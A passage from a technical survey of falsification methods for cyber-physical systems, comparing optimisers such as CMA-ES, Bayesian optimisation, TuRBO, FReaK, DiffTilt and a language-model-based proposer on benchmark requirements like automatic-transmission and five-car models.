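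Refinement let SITAR start with few control points and still find failures in a model that detects how fast a signal falls between 5 and 7 seconds. S-TaLiRo, which used a fixed number of control points, found no failure in 2,000 simulations with two or with four of them, but found one after 17 simulations with eight. SITAR started with two, three or four control points and found a failure each time, after 206 to 575 simulations. In one run, the robustness stayed at the same local minimum from the fourth refinement to the seventh, then fell below zero at the eighth. S-TaLiRo would have been the better choice for an engineer who knew that eight points were enough, but engineers often don't know this in advance.

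Deshmukh and colleagues also compared SITAR and S-TaLiRo on a detailed prototype model of a powertrain's air system, which took almost five seconds to simulate one second of operation. They used three versions of a requirement, each harder to violate than the last. S-TaLiRo was quicker on the easiest, needing 6 simulations to SITAR's 18. On the other two, SITAR needed 31 and 39 simulations, while S-TaLiRo needed 51 and 71. The hardest version took SITAR about 2.4 hours and S-TaLiRo 7.4. On a simpler model of air-fuel control, S-TaLiRo was faster for two of the three requirements.

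SITAR's chance of finding a failure provably approaches 1 as the user allows more refinements, restarts and local steps, as long as all inputs sufficiently similar to a failing one also fail. The proof gives no useful limit on how many simulations this takes.

Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, use a more systematic first stage. They noticed that searches guided only by robustness can spend a long time near local minima, while searches guided only by coverage spend most of their effort on safe inputs. Their method combines the two:

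1. Simulate a set of uniformly chosen inputs.
2. Split the box with a cut across one input, placed to separate runs with below-average robustness from those above average as well as possible. Split the resulting boxes again once they contain enough samples.
3. Choose new inputs from grid cells that the search has not yet visited. Boxes with low robustness or poor coverage receive more of them.
4. Add extra samples to any box that contains an unusually low robustness value, since its average may hide a small failing region.
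5. Start CMA-ES from the lowest points found, and return to the global search if it fails.

Suppose four samples have throttle settings of 10, 20, 80 and 90 and robustness values of 9, 8, 2 and 1. The average robustness is 5, so a cut at a throttle setting of 50 separates the samples above the average from those below it. With messier data, a cut can leave some samples on the wrong side. The method penalises a misplaced sample more if it is far from the cut or if its robustness is far from the average.

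To measure coverage, Adimoolam and colleagues divide the logarithm of the number of visited cells by the logarithm of the total number. In their powertrain test, each of ten inputs is split into ten intervals, which gives $10^{10}$ cells. A search that has visited 1,000 of them scores $3/10 = 0.3$. The measure is useful for comparing searches, but this search has visited only one cell in ten million, far less than the 30% its score might suggest.

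They tested the method on three systems and narrowed the input ranges of the first two to make failures harder to find. In the powertrain model, an air-fuel output had to stay below 0.5 between 5 and 10 seconds. In the automatic transmission, the car had to stay at or below 50 mph in the first 10 seconds while the engine was at or below 2,520 rpm. The third was an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell with several thousand Simulink blocks. The table gives the number of runs that found a failure within the time limit.

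| Method | Powertrain | Transmission | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, then CMA-ES | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| CMA-ES alone | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 or 3 of 4 |
| Random sampling | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| S-TaLiRo with annealing | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Nelder-Mead | none | none | 1 of 1 |

Classification clearly helped on the first two systems. On the powertrain, CMA-ES alone stalled and ran to its 5,000-second limit, while the combined method took 2,101 to 2,891 seconds. CMA-ES alone seems to have lacked the starting points that the global stage provides, since the local search was otherwise the same. The number of CMA-ES successes on the fuel cell differs between the paper's text and its table.

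Random sampling did about as well on the fuel cell. Each simulation took one to two minutes and the time limit was 45 minutes, so each run could try only a few dozen inputs, which left little data for classification. Adimoolam and colleagues suggest that the fuel cell model may have many separate failing regions or a simple objective surface, either of which would reduce the benefit of their method. When they made the grid cells five times narrower in each direction, only one of the four runs succeeded. With four runs per method, small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

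Their method is also guaranteed to find a failure if the outputs vary continuously with the inputs, all inputs in a small ball around some counterexample also fail, the grid is fine enough, and the global search runs long enough. This is essentially the guarantee of an exhaustive grid search, and it has little practical value with $10^{10}$ cells, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

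### Lines and corners

Many failures occur when inputs are at their limits, such as full throttle and no brake. Uniform sampling rarely tries such combinations. With ten inputs, the chance that a sample has all of them within 10% of either limit is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Directly testing the 1,024 corners, where every input is at a limit, needs far fewer samples.

The automatic-transmission requirement AT1 shows how much this can help. With the ten control points used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, full throttle with no brake is a corner of the box and breaks the speed limit. The last two throttle settings have no effect within the time window, so at least four corners fail. A program that tries corners in random order so needs at most about 205 simulations on average. Trying corners may not work for AT51, where ATheNA's study of the model pointed to some throttle settings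 well inside their range. Twenty inputs also give more than a million corners, too many to try them all.

In *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022) became interested in corners after an odd result with SNOBFIT, an optimiser that fits local models to past results. They had given it a cost with only two values, one for passing and one for failing. With no guidance from this cost, SNOBFIT drifted towards the extremes of the input ranges, but it still did at least as well as Nelder-Mead with graded costs. They then proposed a simple baseline, Hybrid-Corner-Random, which mixes corners with random points and uses no optimisation; a more complicated method is hard to justify if it can't beat this baseline.

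Their line-search falsification method adds optimisation to the same idea. It starts from three points, which may be corners or lie on the edges of the input ranges. It draws a line in a random direction through one of them, extends it to the limits of the box, and searches along it for a lower objective value. Each line search is one-dimensional, however many inputs the system has, and the ends of the line provide extreme values to test. When the search settles in a local minimum, it continues from a new point related to the old one. A line across the whole box can also pass over a ridge that would stop a search moving in small steps.

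On their benchmark problems, line search outperformed Nelder-Mead, SNOBFIT and the methods without optimisation. These comparisons all used the additive version of robustness, so they don't show how line search would perform with the standard minimum and maximum. Ramezani found some exceptions. On some easy problems, Hybrid-Corner-Random was best because corners or random points were enough. On some of the hardest, a model-based method that concentrates on small regions did better than line search, particularly when the failures lay in a narrow area inside the input ranges.

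## Optimisers that learn a model from past simulations

A sampling search such as CMA-ES spends almost no time deciding what to simulate next. This suits simulations that take a tenth of a second, but not ones that take ten minutes. If one method needs 500 simulations to find a failure and another needs only 50 but takes longer to choose each one, the second finishes sooner as long as each choice takes less than $9t$ seconds, where $t$ is the length of a simulation in seconds. That limit is 9 seconds for a one-second simulation and an hour and a half for a ten-minute one.

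Model-based optimisers use this time to fit a surrogate, which is a fast model, to the simulations run so far. Some surrogates predict the objective value directly from the inputs, and others approximate the system itself.

### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is the best-known method that models the cost. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works for falsification:

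1. Simulate some random inputs. They used twice as many as the search has dimensions.
2. Fit a probabilistic model to all the costs so far.
3. Use an acquisition function, which scores how useful it would be to simulate each input, to choose the next one.
4. Simulate it. Stop if the cost is below zero, and otherwise return to step 2.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives every input $x$ a predicted cost $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It relies on a kernel, a function that sets how closely the costs at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is

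$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the costs and $\ell$ is the distance over which they stay similar. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the list of costs so far, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between the simulated inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_x$ the kernel values between $x$ and each of them. If the model's prediction before any data is zero, then

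$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{c}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x$$

*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses this zero starting value. In falsification, this means the model predicts an objective value right at the threshold wherever it has no data.

A widely used acquisition function is expected improvement. If $b$ is the lowest cost so far, it is the average amount by which a simulation at $x$ would beat $b$, counting a worse result as zero:

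$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (b - \mu(x))\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{b-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Low predicted cost and high uncertainty both raise the score. Rewarding uncertainty makes the search explore.

The toy function has a near miss at $x=-1$ and a failure around $x=1.5$. Suppose the program has simulated $x=-1$ (cost 0.3) and $x=3$ (cost 2.8), and uses $\ell = 1$ and $s = 2$. At $x=-1.2$, close to the best point so far, the model predicts a cost of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the expected improvement is 0.16. At $x=-3$ it predicts 0.04 with a standard deviation of 1.98, and the expected improvement is 0.93, the highest in the range. So the program simulates $x=-3$ and gets a cost of 2.3. Its next choice is near $x=0.5$, in the wide gap between the first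 two points.

### Jumps, plateaus and too many inputs

The kernel above assumes that the cost changes smoothly. When the cost jumps, a smooth curve through the samples on both sides often overshoots, and the overshoot can look like a promising dip where none exists. If all the samples lie on a plateau, with a robustness of 0.5 for example, the best fit is a flat surface with little uncertainty anywhere. Expected improvement is then close to zero for every input and gives the search almost no guidance.

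Ramezani and colleagues included a requirement of this kind, which forbids a car from passing through a particular sequence of gears at particular times. Standard Bayesian optimisation found no failure in 20 runs of 1,000 simulations each, while Hybrid-Corner-Random, the baseline without optimisation, found one in 30% of its runs.

Having many inputs causes two problems. The search usually needs more simulations, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of their number, so fitting 1,000 takes about 1,000 times as long as fitting 100. The model's uncertainty is also highest near the edges of the box, where it has to extrapolate, and with many inputs nearly all of the box is near an edge. The share of the box where at least one input is within 5% of its range from a limit is 65% with 10 inputs and 98.5% with 40. The search can use up all its simulations there without trying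 a promising region in the interior.

Standard Bayesian optimisation tends to sample near the edges of the search space, which helps when the failures are there. On one automatic-transmission requirement with 40 inputs, it found a failure after 13 simulations on average, but it never found one on three other requirements with the same inputs, where the failures lie away from the corners.

### Searching a smaller space

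Random embeddings reduce the number of dimensions to search. For example, the program might search over 4 numbers and compute each of the 40 inputs as a random weighted sum of them. This works if the objective function depends on only a few combinations of inputs. Ramezani and colleagues note that a 2017 study by Deshmukh, Horvat and others used an embedding method called REMBO for falsification and got results comparable to those of CMA-ES. But the study used a different embedding for each example and gave no rule for choosing the embedding's size.

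Embeddings also push the search back to the edges, because REMBO moves any input that falls outside its range to the nearest limit. If the weighted sums have a standard deviation twice the distance from the middle of the range to either limit, about 62% of the inputs end up on a limit. Two successors, HeSBO and ALEBO, build the embedding differently but still depend on its size.

TuRBO keeps all the dimensions but fits a Gaussian process only inside a trust region, a smaller box within the search space, centred on the best point so far. The region doubles in size after a series of improvements and halves when the search stops improving. Once the region falls below a minimum size, TuRBO discards it and starts another. A local model is easier to fit around a jump because the region can shrink until it contains only one side of the jump.

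Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues developed SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart) for falsification. It uses a global Gaussian process, fitted over the whole box, to choose where each local search starts, and a local one to guide the steps nearby. When the local model predicts little further improvement, SOAR uses the global model to choose a new starting point. Unlike a random restart, this uses everything the earlier local searches found.

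Ramezani and colleagues compared TuRBO with standard Bayesian optimisation, line search and Hybrid-Corner-Random. The table gives the share of 20 runs that found a failure within 1,000 simulations, with the average number of simulations in successful runs in brackets. The TuRBO results are for the lower confidence bound, an acquisition rule described below.

| Requirement | Inputs | Standard Bayesian | TuRBO | Line search | Hybrid-Corner-Random |
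|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, second | 40 | 100% (13) | 100% (87) | 100% (187) | 100% (3) |
| Transmission, seventh | 40 | 0% | 100% (242) | 100% (121) | 0% |
| Five cars, fourth | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 10% (620) | 0% |
| Five cars, fourth | 8 | 0% | 80% (348) | 40% (381) | 0% |
| Magnet, second | 12 | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 80% (253) | 100% (83) |
| F-16 | 3 | 25% (685) | 70% (303) | 65% (530) | 5% (767) |

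TuRBO was far better when the failures lay in a small region inside the input ranges, and far worse on the magnet, where failures occur only when some inputs are at their limits. Testers rarely know beforehand which kind of problem they have, but a few dozen runs of Hybrid-Corner-Random would find the easy corner failures before the more computationally demanding search starts.

An engineer with a guess about where failures lie can supply it through πBO, which multiplies the acquisition value by $\pi(x)^{\beta/j}$. The probability distribution $\pi$ expresses the guess, $\beta$ is the engineer's confidence in it, and $j$ counts the simulations so far. The exponent shrinks as $j$ grows, so a wrong guess gradually loses its influence. Ramezani and colleagues used a U-shaped distribution that gives the outer parts of each input's range four times the weight of the inner parts.

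The guess can influence the search for a long time when there are many inputs. With $\beta = 10$, the preference for an outer value of a single input falls to a factor of 1.15 by the hundredth simulation. But if the weights multiply across 40 inputs, a point with outer values for all of them still gets 256 times the weight of a point with none. This may help explain why πBO succeeded in at most one of 20 runs on each of the three 40-input transmission problems whose failures lie away from the corners. On a ten-input problem where the guess was also wrong, it succeeded in 90% of runs or more.

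### Aiming below zero

Expected improvement suits a search for the minimum, but falsification only requires finding a negative cost. Suppose the best cost so far is 0.3, and one candidate has a predicted cost of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while another has a predicted cost of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The first has the higher expected improvement, 0.100 against 0.056, but its chance of a negative cost is only about 3 in 100,000, compared with 6.7% for the second.

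The probability of improvement, $\Phi\big((\tau - \mu(x))/\sigma(x)\big)$, is the chance that the cost falls below a target $\tau$. Ramezani and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0 or $-1$ instead of the best cost so far. They also tried Thompson sampling, which draws one random cost surface from the model and simulates its lowest point, and the lower confidence bound, which picks the input with the lowest value of

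$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad \beta = \sqrt{0.125 \ln(2j+1)}$$

This $\beta$ is a separate setting from the one in πBO. It rises from 0.62 at the tenth simulation to 0.97 at the thousandth, so exploration gets a little more weight over time.

Over 11 hard problems, TuRBO succeeded most often with the lower confidence bound, in about 80% of runs, compared with 76% with Thompson sampling, 75% with a target of $-1$ and 70% with a target of 0. Most of these gaps are small, but on the five-car problem with 40 inputs, TuRBO never succeeded with a target of 0 and succeeded in 60% of runs with a target of $-1$. Ramezani and colleagues attribute this to the problem's lowest reachable cost being close to $-1$. They expect a target of $-1$ to do badly on problems whose lowest cost lies between $-1$ and 0. They recommend the lower confidence bound partly because it needs no target.

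ConBO-LS, the Bayesian method that the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox uses in the competition, is meant for systems with several requirements joined by "and", and searches for violations of all of them together. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say it exploits the dependencies between requirements. For example, one run at full throttle gives information about limits on both vehicle speed and engine speed. When a system has only one requirement, the method reduces to standard Bayesian optimisation.

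### Modelling the system instead of the cost

A model of the cost applies to only one requirement, so if a speed limit within a larger formula changes from 120 to 110, the program may have to learn a new one. A model of the system predicts the system's outputs, and the program can use them to compute the robustness of any requirement.

ARIsTEO does this for simulators that take hours per run. Its loop, as Khandait and colleagues describe it, resembles FalConN's. ARIsTEO fits a surrogate to a single run of the real simulator, uses the S-TaLiRo toolbox to search the surrogate for a failure, and refits the surrogate whenever the real system passes the proposed test.

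For the 2026 competition, the surrogate was a simple linear formula. For one input $u$ and one output $y$, it has the form

$$y_t = a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + b_1 u_{t-2} + b_2 u_{t-3}$$

The program has only four coefficients to estimate, so one run of the real system may be enough for a first guess. But a single linear formula cannot represent a gear change or an emergency brake that engages at a threshold. ARIsTEO therefore relies on its refinement loop to make the formula accurate enough near candidate failures.

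FReaK also uses linear equations, but in more variables. It relies on Koopman linearisation, which adds functions of the state until the dynamics become approximately linear. Suppose a system follows

$$s_1' = 0.9\,s_1, \qquad s_2' = 0.5\,s_2 + s_1^2$$

where the prime marks the next time step. The square makes it nonlinear. If $z = s_1^2$ becomes a third variable, then $z' = 0.81\,z$ and $s_2' = 0.5\,s_2 + z$, and all three equations are linear. Few real systems allow an exact version with finitely many variables, so FReaK fits an approximate one to simulation data.

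Linear equations make the rest of the search much easier. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes how FReaK computes the set of states that the surrogate can reach, then finds the least robust trajectory within it by mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables can encode choices such as which half of an "or" to satisfy. A later version replaces these variables with weights and adjusts the weights after each real simulation, according to the moments that determined the robustness. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is faster to solve.

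In the 2025 competition, when tools could choose the form of the input, FReaK was the best entrant on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list. It broke AT1 after an average of 4.8 simulations. It broke the gear requirements AT51 and AT54 in every run, after an average of 8.7 and 2.4 simulations, despite the plateaus that stop many other methods. Long requirements with nested time conditions are harder for it because the program must represent many separate moments. It needed 177 and 111 simulations on CC4 and CCx, two requirements for the line of five cars.

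Decision trees handle jumps naturally because they consist of yes-or-no questions such as "is the throttle at 10 seconds above 80?" FlexiFal, a tool by Kundu, Gon and Ray, can use either a neural network or a decision tree as its surrogate. The tree version, DTFal, looks for branches that predict a violation. The questions along such a branch give a range for each input, and DTFal tries inputs from those ranges on the real system. An engineer can also read the branch as a rough explanation of the failure. However, choosing good questions requires enough failing or nearly failing runs, which are scarce at the start of a hard search.

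### Learned automata

FalCAuN models the system as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output with every transition. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) tested it on the automatic transmission. He restricted the throttle to 0 or 100 and the brake to 0 or 325, which gives four possible inputs at each of 30 time steps, or about $10^{18}$ sequences. FalCAuN learns the machine from some of these sequences.

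A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite-state machine, then looks for a violation. If it finds one, the tool tries the same inputs on the simulator, and the learner uses any false alarm as new data. If it finds none, the tool looks for inputs on which the machine and the simulator behave differently. Waga's main addition was to guide this second search with robustness, using hill climbing or a genetic algorithm, so that it concentrates on inputs close to a violation.

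On 12 gear requirements, the genetic version of FalCAuN found violations of all 12 in about two minutes, while Breach, running CMA-ES, found violations of nine. On nine requirements that the car must not first go fast and then slow down suddenly, FalCAuN found violations of 6.9 on average and Breach 2.6, but FalCAuN took 163 minutes and Breach 22. FalCAuN had a smaller search space because it considered only extreme inputs, while Breach searched the full ranges. This restriction would also make FalCAuN miss any failure that needs half throttle.

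Learning the system helped most when there were many similar requirements. Going from 2 requirements to 18 raised Breach's time from 3 minutes to 12, while FalCAuN's stayed at about 3. But the learned machine was accurate mainly near the failures the tool had been looking for. Waga took ten machines learned from one set of requirements and checked them against four new requirements. The machines predicted 34 violations, but only 5 were real. In most of the false alarms the system came close to a violation, so a reused machine could still suggest good starting points.

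### Steering a generative model

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, from July 2026, uses a diffusion model as its surrogate. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into new examples that resemble their training data by removing the noise in small steps. DiffTilt trains one on input signals paired with the outputs they produce, so that it generates both together. Training uses 500 or 4,000 random simulations and takes under four hours on one high-end processor. DiffTilt then uses the same model, without retraining, for every requirement on that system.

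For each requirement, DiffTilt trains a second network to predict a score $S(x,y)$ that is higher when robustness is lower. It then changes the probability of each pair from $p(x,y)$ to

$$p_\beta(x,y) \propto p(x,y)\,e^{\beta S(x,y)}$$

Suppose 1% of the generated pairs are failures and every failure scores one point more than every safe pair. With $\beta = 5$, the odds of a failure rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so 60% of the new samples are failures. This tilting raises the share of failures only if $e^{\beta S}$ is higher on average for failures than for safe pairs. A score fitted to a plateau may not meet this condition.

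The tool uses the slope of the score to push each denoising step towards failure. It generates several candidates, picks one at random, favouring high scores, and runs only its input on the real simulator. This run produces either a counterexample or new data for the score network. The slope comes entirely from the learned networks, so the real simulator does not have to supply derivatives.

DiffTilt did worse than FReaK on the automatic transmission. It never found a violation of AT1, AT51 or AT54, and it usually needed more simulations than FReaK on the other requirements. It did best on long, nested requirements for the five cars. The table compares FReaK with the version of DiffTilt trained on 4,000 simulations, which starts each search with 16 samples.

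| Requirement | FReaK: runs out of 10 | FReaK: simulations | DiffTilt: runs out of 10 | DiffTilt: simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 10 | 2.1 | 10 | 10.6 |
| AT6b | 10 | 6.2 | 10 | 25.5 |
| CC4 | 10 | 176.7 | 3 | 25.3 |
| CC5 | 10 | 48.2 | 9 | 19.7 |
| CCx | 10 | 110.5 | 10 | 18.1 |

These counts leave out DiffTilt's 4,000 training simulations. FReaK's averages for all six five-car requirements add up to about 348, so DiffTilt would have to reuse its model for many more requirements before it used fewer simulations overall. DiffTilt also stopped each run after at most 46 simulations, so its average for CC4 covers only the three runs that succeeded within that limit and doesn't show how long the other seven would have taken.

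The other test was a tractor with a trailer that has to reach a goal position. The requirement is that the vehicle never gets there, so violating it means finding a successful manoeuvre. With 4,000 training simulations, DiffTilt succeeded in every run of all six scenarios. FReaK also always succeeded in the two parking scenarios, but in two others it succeeded in only one of ten runs. DiffTilt used a detailed objective that measures progress over the whole trajectory, which FReaK cannot use, and this may account for much of the difference.

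### Language models as proposers

A large language model can choose the next simulation without being fitted to results from earlier simulations. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a language model to choose the inputs for one simulation at a time. The prompt gives the requirement, the name and range of each input, and the ten most recent simulations. The model returns a list of input values, the simulator runs with them, and the program adds the result to the next prompt. There are no initial random samples, so the model also chooses the first simulation.

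For each past result, the program includes in the prompt the robustness value, the relevant outputs at several times, and the critical time with the signal values at that moment. For the near miss on AT1, the prompt gives the car's top speed and when the car reached it.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 21 competition requirements, with ten runs each. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the requirements when compared with the tools from the 2025 competition, counting ties with FReaK on AT52 and the F-16. On six requirements, it found a failure with its first simulation in every run. On CCx, it needed 9 simulations on average, while FReaK needed 111.

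To find out which information helped, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, four versions of the prompt. The first contained only unnamed numbers and robustness values, and each later version added more information. The table shows successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs.

| Requirement | Numbers only | Names and requirement added | Output values added | Critical time added |
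|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9; 25.2 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| AT6b | 5; 60.2 | 9; 50.7 | 10; 14.2 | 10; 9.3 |
| CC3 | 10; 14.7 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |
| CC5 | 10; 12.0 | 5; 59.0 | 4; 49.5 | 7; 29.0 |

For AT1, the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" make the answer nearly obvious. AT6b requires the car to stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. To break it, the car has to accelerate quickly at low engine speed. The outputs of earlier runs helped much more here than the names did. On CC5, which combines several time conditions on two gaps between cars, the extra information made the small model worse.

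Names do not explain every quick success. The six requirements that LLM-Falsifier broke at the first attempt include NNx, which applies to the levitating magnet. GPT-5-nano also broke NNx at the first attempt in all ten runs when it had only unnamed numbers, although uniform sampling never did. This may be because language models tend to propose regular patterns, such as the same value for every control point, which random sampling almost never produces.

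The main model never broke AT51, AT54, the steam-condenser requirement SC or NNβ, which is the main magnet requirement NN with a different tolerance. It broke NN in one run of ten, after 97 simulations, whereas uniform sampling broke it in all ten, after 39 on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped each run at 100 simulations to save money, while the competition allows 1,500, so LLM-Falsifier might have succeeded more often with the full budget. The lower limit could help explain its results on CC4, where it succeeded in five runs, after 59 simulations on average. It explains the failures on the other five requirements less well, because FReaK broke each of them in fewer than 50 simulations on average.

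Larger models did better on the hard cases. GPT-5-mini found a violation of CCx in every run, GPT-5-nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. But GPT-5-mini took 82 seconds per step on the automatic transmission, compared with 4 for gpt-oss-20b. Even if it needed only a tenth as many simulations as an optimiser that chose inputs almost instantly, it would save time only when each simulation took more than about 9 seconds.

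### Signal names and the black box

LLM-Falsifier treats the system as a black box in the sense that it uses no derivatives or equations. The names and ranges describe the system's inputs and outputs, although the program extracts many of them from the model's files. However, the language model already contains a lot of knowledge about cars, including the fact that opening the throttle makes them faster. A numerical optimiser has to learn this from simulations. Comparing the two therefore measures the value of that prior knowledge as well as the quality of the search.

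ATheNA's hand-made cost functions rely on even more knowledge of the system, and LLM-Falsifier does not need them. But the automatic transmission is a public benchmark, and papers that discuss its failures may have been in the language models' training data. It is therefore unclear from the experiments whether the models relied on memory of the benchmark or on general knowledge of cars. Testing them on an unpublished system, or swapping the labels "throttle" and "brake", would help to separate the two.

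An engineer testing a real car knows the names of the inputs and has no reason to withhold them from the search. However, the names may lead the search to the same failures the engineer would have thought of anyway. If a software error makes a controller fail at 35% throttle, nothing in its signal names will indicate this, whereas a numerical search is not biased against trying that setting.

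## Exploring over whole trajectories

CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation choose a complete disturbance trajectory before the simulation starts and use only the objective value computed at the end. A tester can instead build the trajectory piece by piece, observing how the system responds before choosing the next piece. This matters most in long runs, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each of 20 time steps, there are $10^{20}$ trajectories. Trying them all at one simulation per second would take about three trillion years. Corso and colleagues consider this exponential growth the biggest drawback of optimising over whole trajectories.

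### Why step-by-step noise explores so little

Many systems respond mainly to a sustained push. Drawing a new random value at every time step rarely produces one, because independent values tend to cancel out. Suppose each value is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and the system fails only if the average over the run exceeds 0.5. The average of $n$ independent values has a standard deviation of $0.58/\sqrt{n}$. If the run has five segments with a constant value in each, the chance of failure is about 2.5%. With 100 independent steps it is about one in $10^{19}$, even though each value has the same range.

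The 100-step version can represent every trajectory that the five-segment version can, and many more, but its samples almost never contain a sustained push. An optimiser that starts from these samples has the same problem, because each of them averages close to zero.

Noise that persists from one step to the next explores more than independent noise. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) drew the controls of a simulated ship from a mean-reverting process, which drifts back towards zero at a rate of 0.15 per unit of time. If one unit is one step, the average of 100 such values varies about as much as the average of eight independent ones.

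### Choosing the time resolution

Starting with a few long segments is therefore sensible, especially if the search often tries values at the limits, as line-search falsification does. But long segments can't represent the rapid changes that some failures require.

Changing the form of the signal can help more than adding control points. If the search also chooses when the input changes, a signal with three constant values takes five numbers, three for the values and two for the switching times. The signal can then include a short burst of braking without fine control over the rest of the run. Ramezani also describes a pulse generator with five settings, for the signal's two levels, its period, the width of each pulse and the delay before the first. To switch the brake on and off every half second for 50 seconds, a search with evenly spaced control points needs 100 of them, while the pulse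 generator needs five numbers. With a long enough period, it can also produce constant inputs and single steps. However, it can't produce an irregular sequence, so a tester who uses it assumes that the failure has a regular rhythm.

The search can also adjust the input's time resolution. SITAR adds time points when coarse inputs find no failure, and the nested form of simulated annealing searches over the number of time points. Both still simulate whole trajectories. Other methods set the duration of each new segment as they build the trajectory.

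### Growing a tree of reached states

Rapidly-exploring random trees come from path planning for robots. The program stores the states that the simulator has reached, each linked to the state before it and the disturbance that connects them. Corso and colleagues describe the basic loop:

1. Pick a random target in the state space.
2. Find the stored state nearest to the target.
3. Look for a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the target, for example by trying several at random.
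4. Simulate that disturbance for one step and add the resulting state to the tree.

The loop ends when a new state is a failure or the budget runs out.

An invented example shows why the tree spreads. A vehicle starts at position 0, moves by $+1$ or $-1$ at each step, and fails on reaching 20. A random run of 20 steps reaches 20 only if every move is $+1$, a chance of about one in a million. The tree instead picks targets uniformly between $-20$ and 20. While the tree covers only a small part of that range, most targets lie beyond its ends, so the nearest stored state is usually at one end and the new step extends the tree. On average, the tree reaches 20 after about 144 rounds of the loop.

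The method depends heavily on what "nearest" means. A car five metres from the target position but driving away at speed may be harder to bring there than a car 50 metres away already heading towards it. Kim and colleagues, whose work Corso and colleagues summarise, replaced distance with an estimate of the time needed to reach the target. Calculating this time exactly requires the system's equations, but simulations can approximate it.

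Unreachable states cause another problem. If disturbances can push an aircraft only slightly off course, it can never reach most random targets, and the program keeps trying to extend the same few states at the edge of the reachable region. Kim and colleagues add a penalty to a state's distance each time an attempt to extend it fails. They also widen the distribution of targets when the tree often fails to grow towards them, and narrow it when growth usually succeeds. Other versions also use robustness. For example, Dreossi and colleagues extend the stored state with the lowest robustness so far among those within a fixed distance of the target.

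Building a random tree requires reading the simulator's state after every step and returning to stored states, either by loading them or by replaying the disturbances from the start. Replaying works only if the simulator is deterministic. Koschi and colleagues developed a version that starts from a collision and works backwards, which requires a simulator that can start from any observed state. This version took more computing time but was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system.

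### Joining separate segments

Multiple shooting simulates several short trajectory segments, without requiring each to start where the previous one ended, and then adjusts them until they join up. In *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues start the sequence in an allowed initial state, end it in an unsafe one, and minimise the sum of the gaps between segments. If all the gaps close, the segments form a real counterexample.

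Local descent works better on short segments than on one long run. An early change has less time to grow, and the segments can be joined at the points where the system switches mode. The simulation is then smooth within each segment, so its slope is meaningful.

Zutshi and colleagues tested the idea on a bouncing ball that loses a quarter of its vertical speed at each bounce. The task was to find an initial position and velocity that would send the ball through a box 0.1 units wide, about 330 units away, within 40 seconds. Three of 100,000 random simulations succeeded. Splicing found a solution in two seconds, while S-TaLiRo, the robustness-guided toolbox, found none in an hour.

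The two seconds don't include the work of another program, which had already used the ball's equations to show that a solution would need exactly five bounces. The splicing itself used derivatives. All four of the solution's starting values were within about 2% of a limit, so a baseline that favours values near the limits would have been a harder test than uniform sampling.

A later version by Zutshi and colleagues works with a black box. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the program divides the state space into cells, simulates short segments from random states in each cell it reaches, and records which cells lead to which. It then looks for a chain of cells from an initial state to a failure and runs the chain's disturbances as one continuous simulation. The run usually departs from the chain, because each segment started at a different point in its cell from where the previous segment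 ended. If the run does not reach a failure, the program makes the cells smaller and tries again. The method needs no derivatives, but the simulator must be able to start from any state the program picks, which many large simulators can't do.

### Searching a tree of choices

A tree can also branch on disturbances instead of states. Monte Carlo tree search, which ForeSee uses to choose between parts of a formula, is best known for its use in programs that play Go. In falsification, each level of the tree can represent the input during one segment of the run, in order from the first.

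Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, combined this with ordinary optimisers. For a car with a throttle and a brake, they split the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, which gives 15 regions per segment. With five segments there are about 759,000 sequences of regions. The program repeats four steps:

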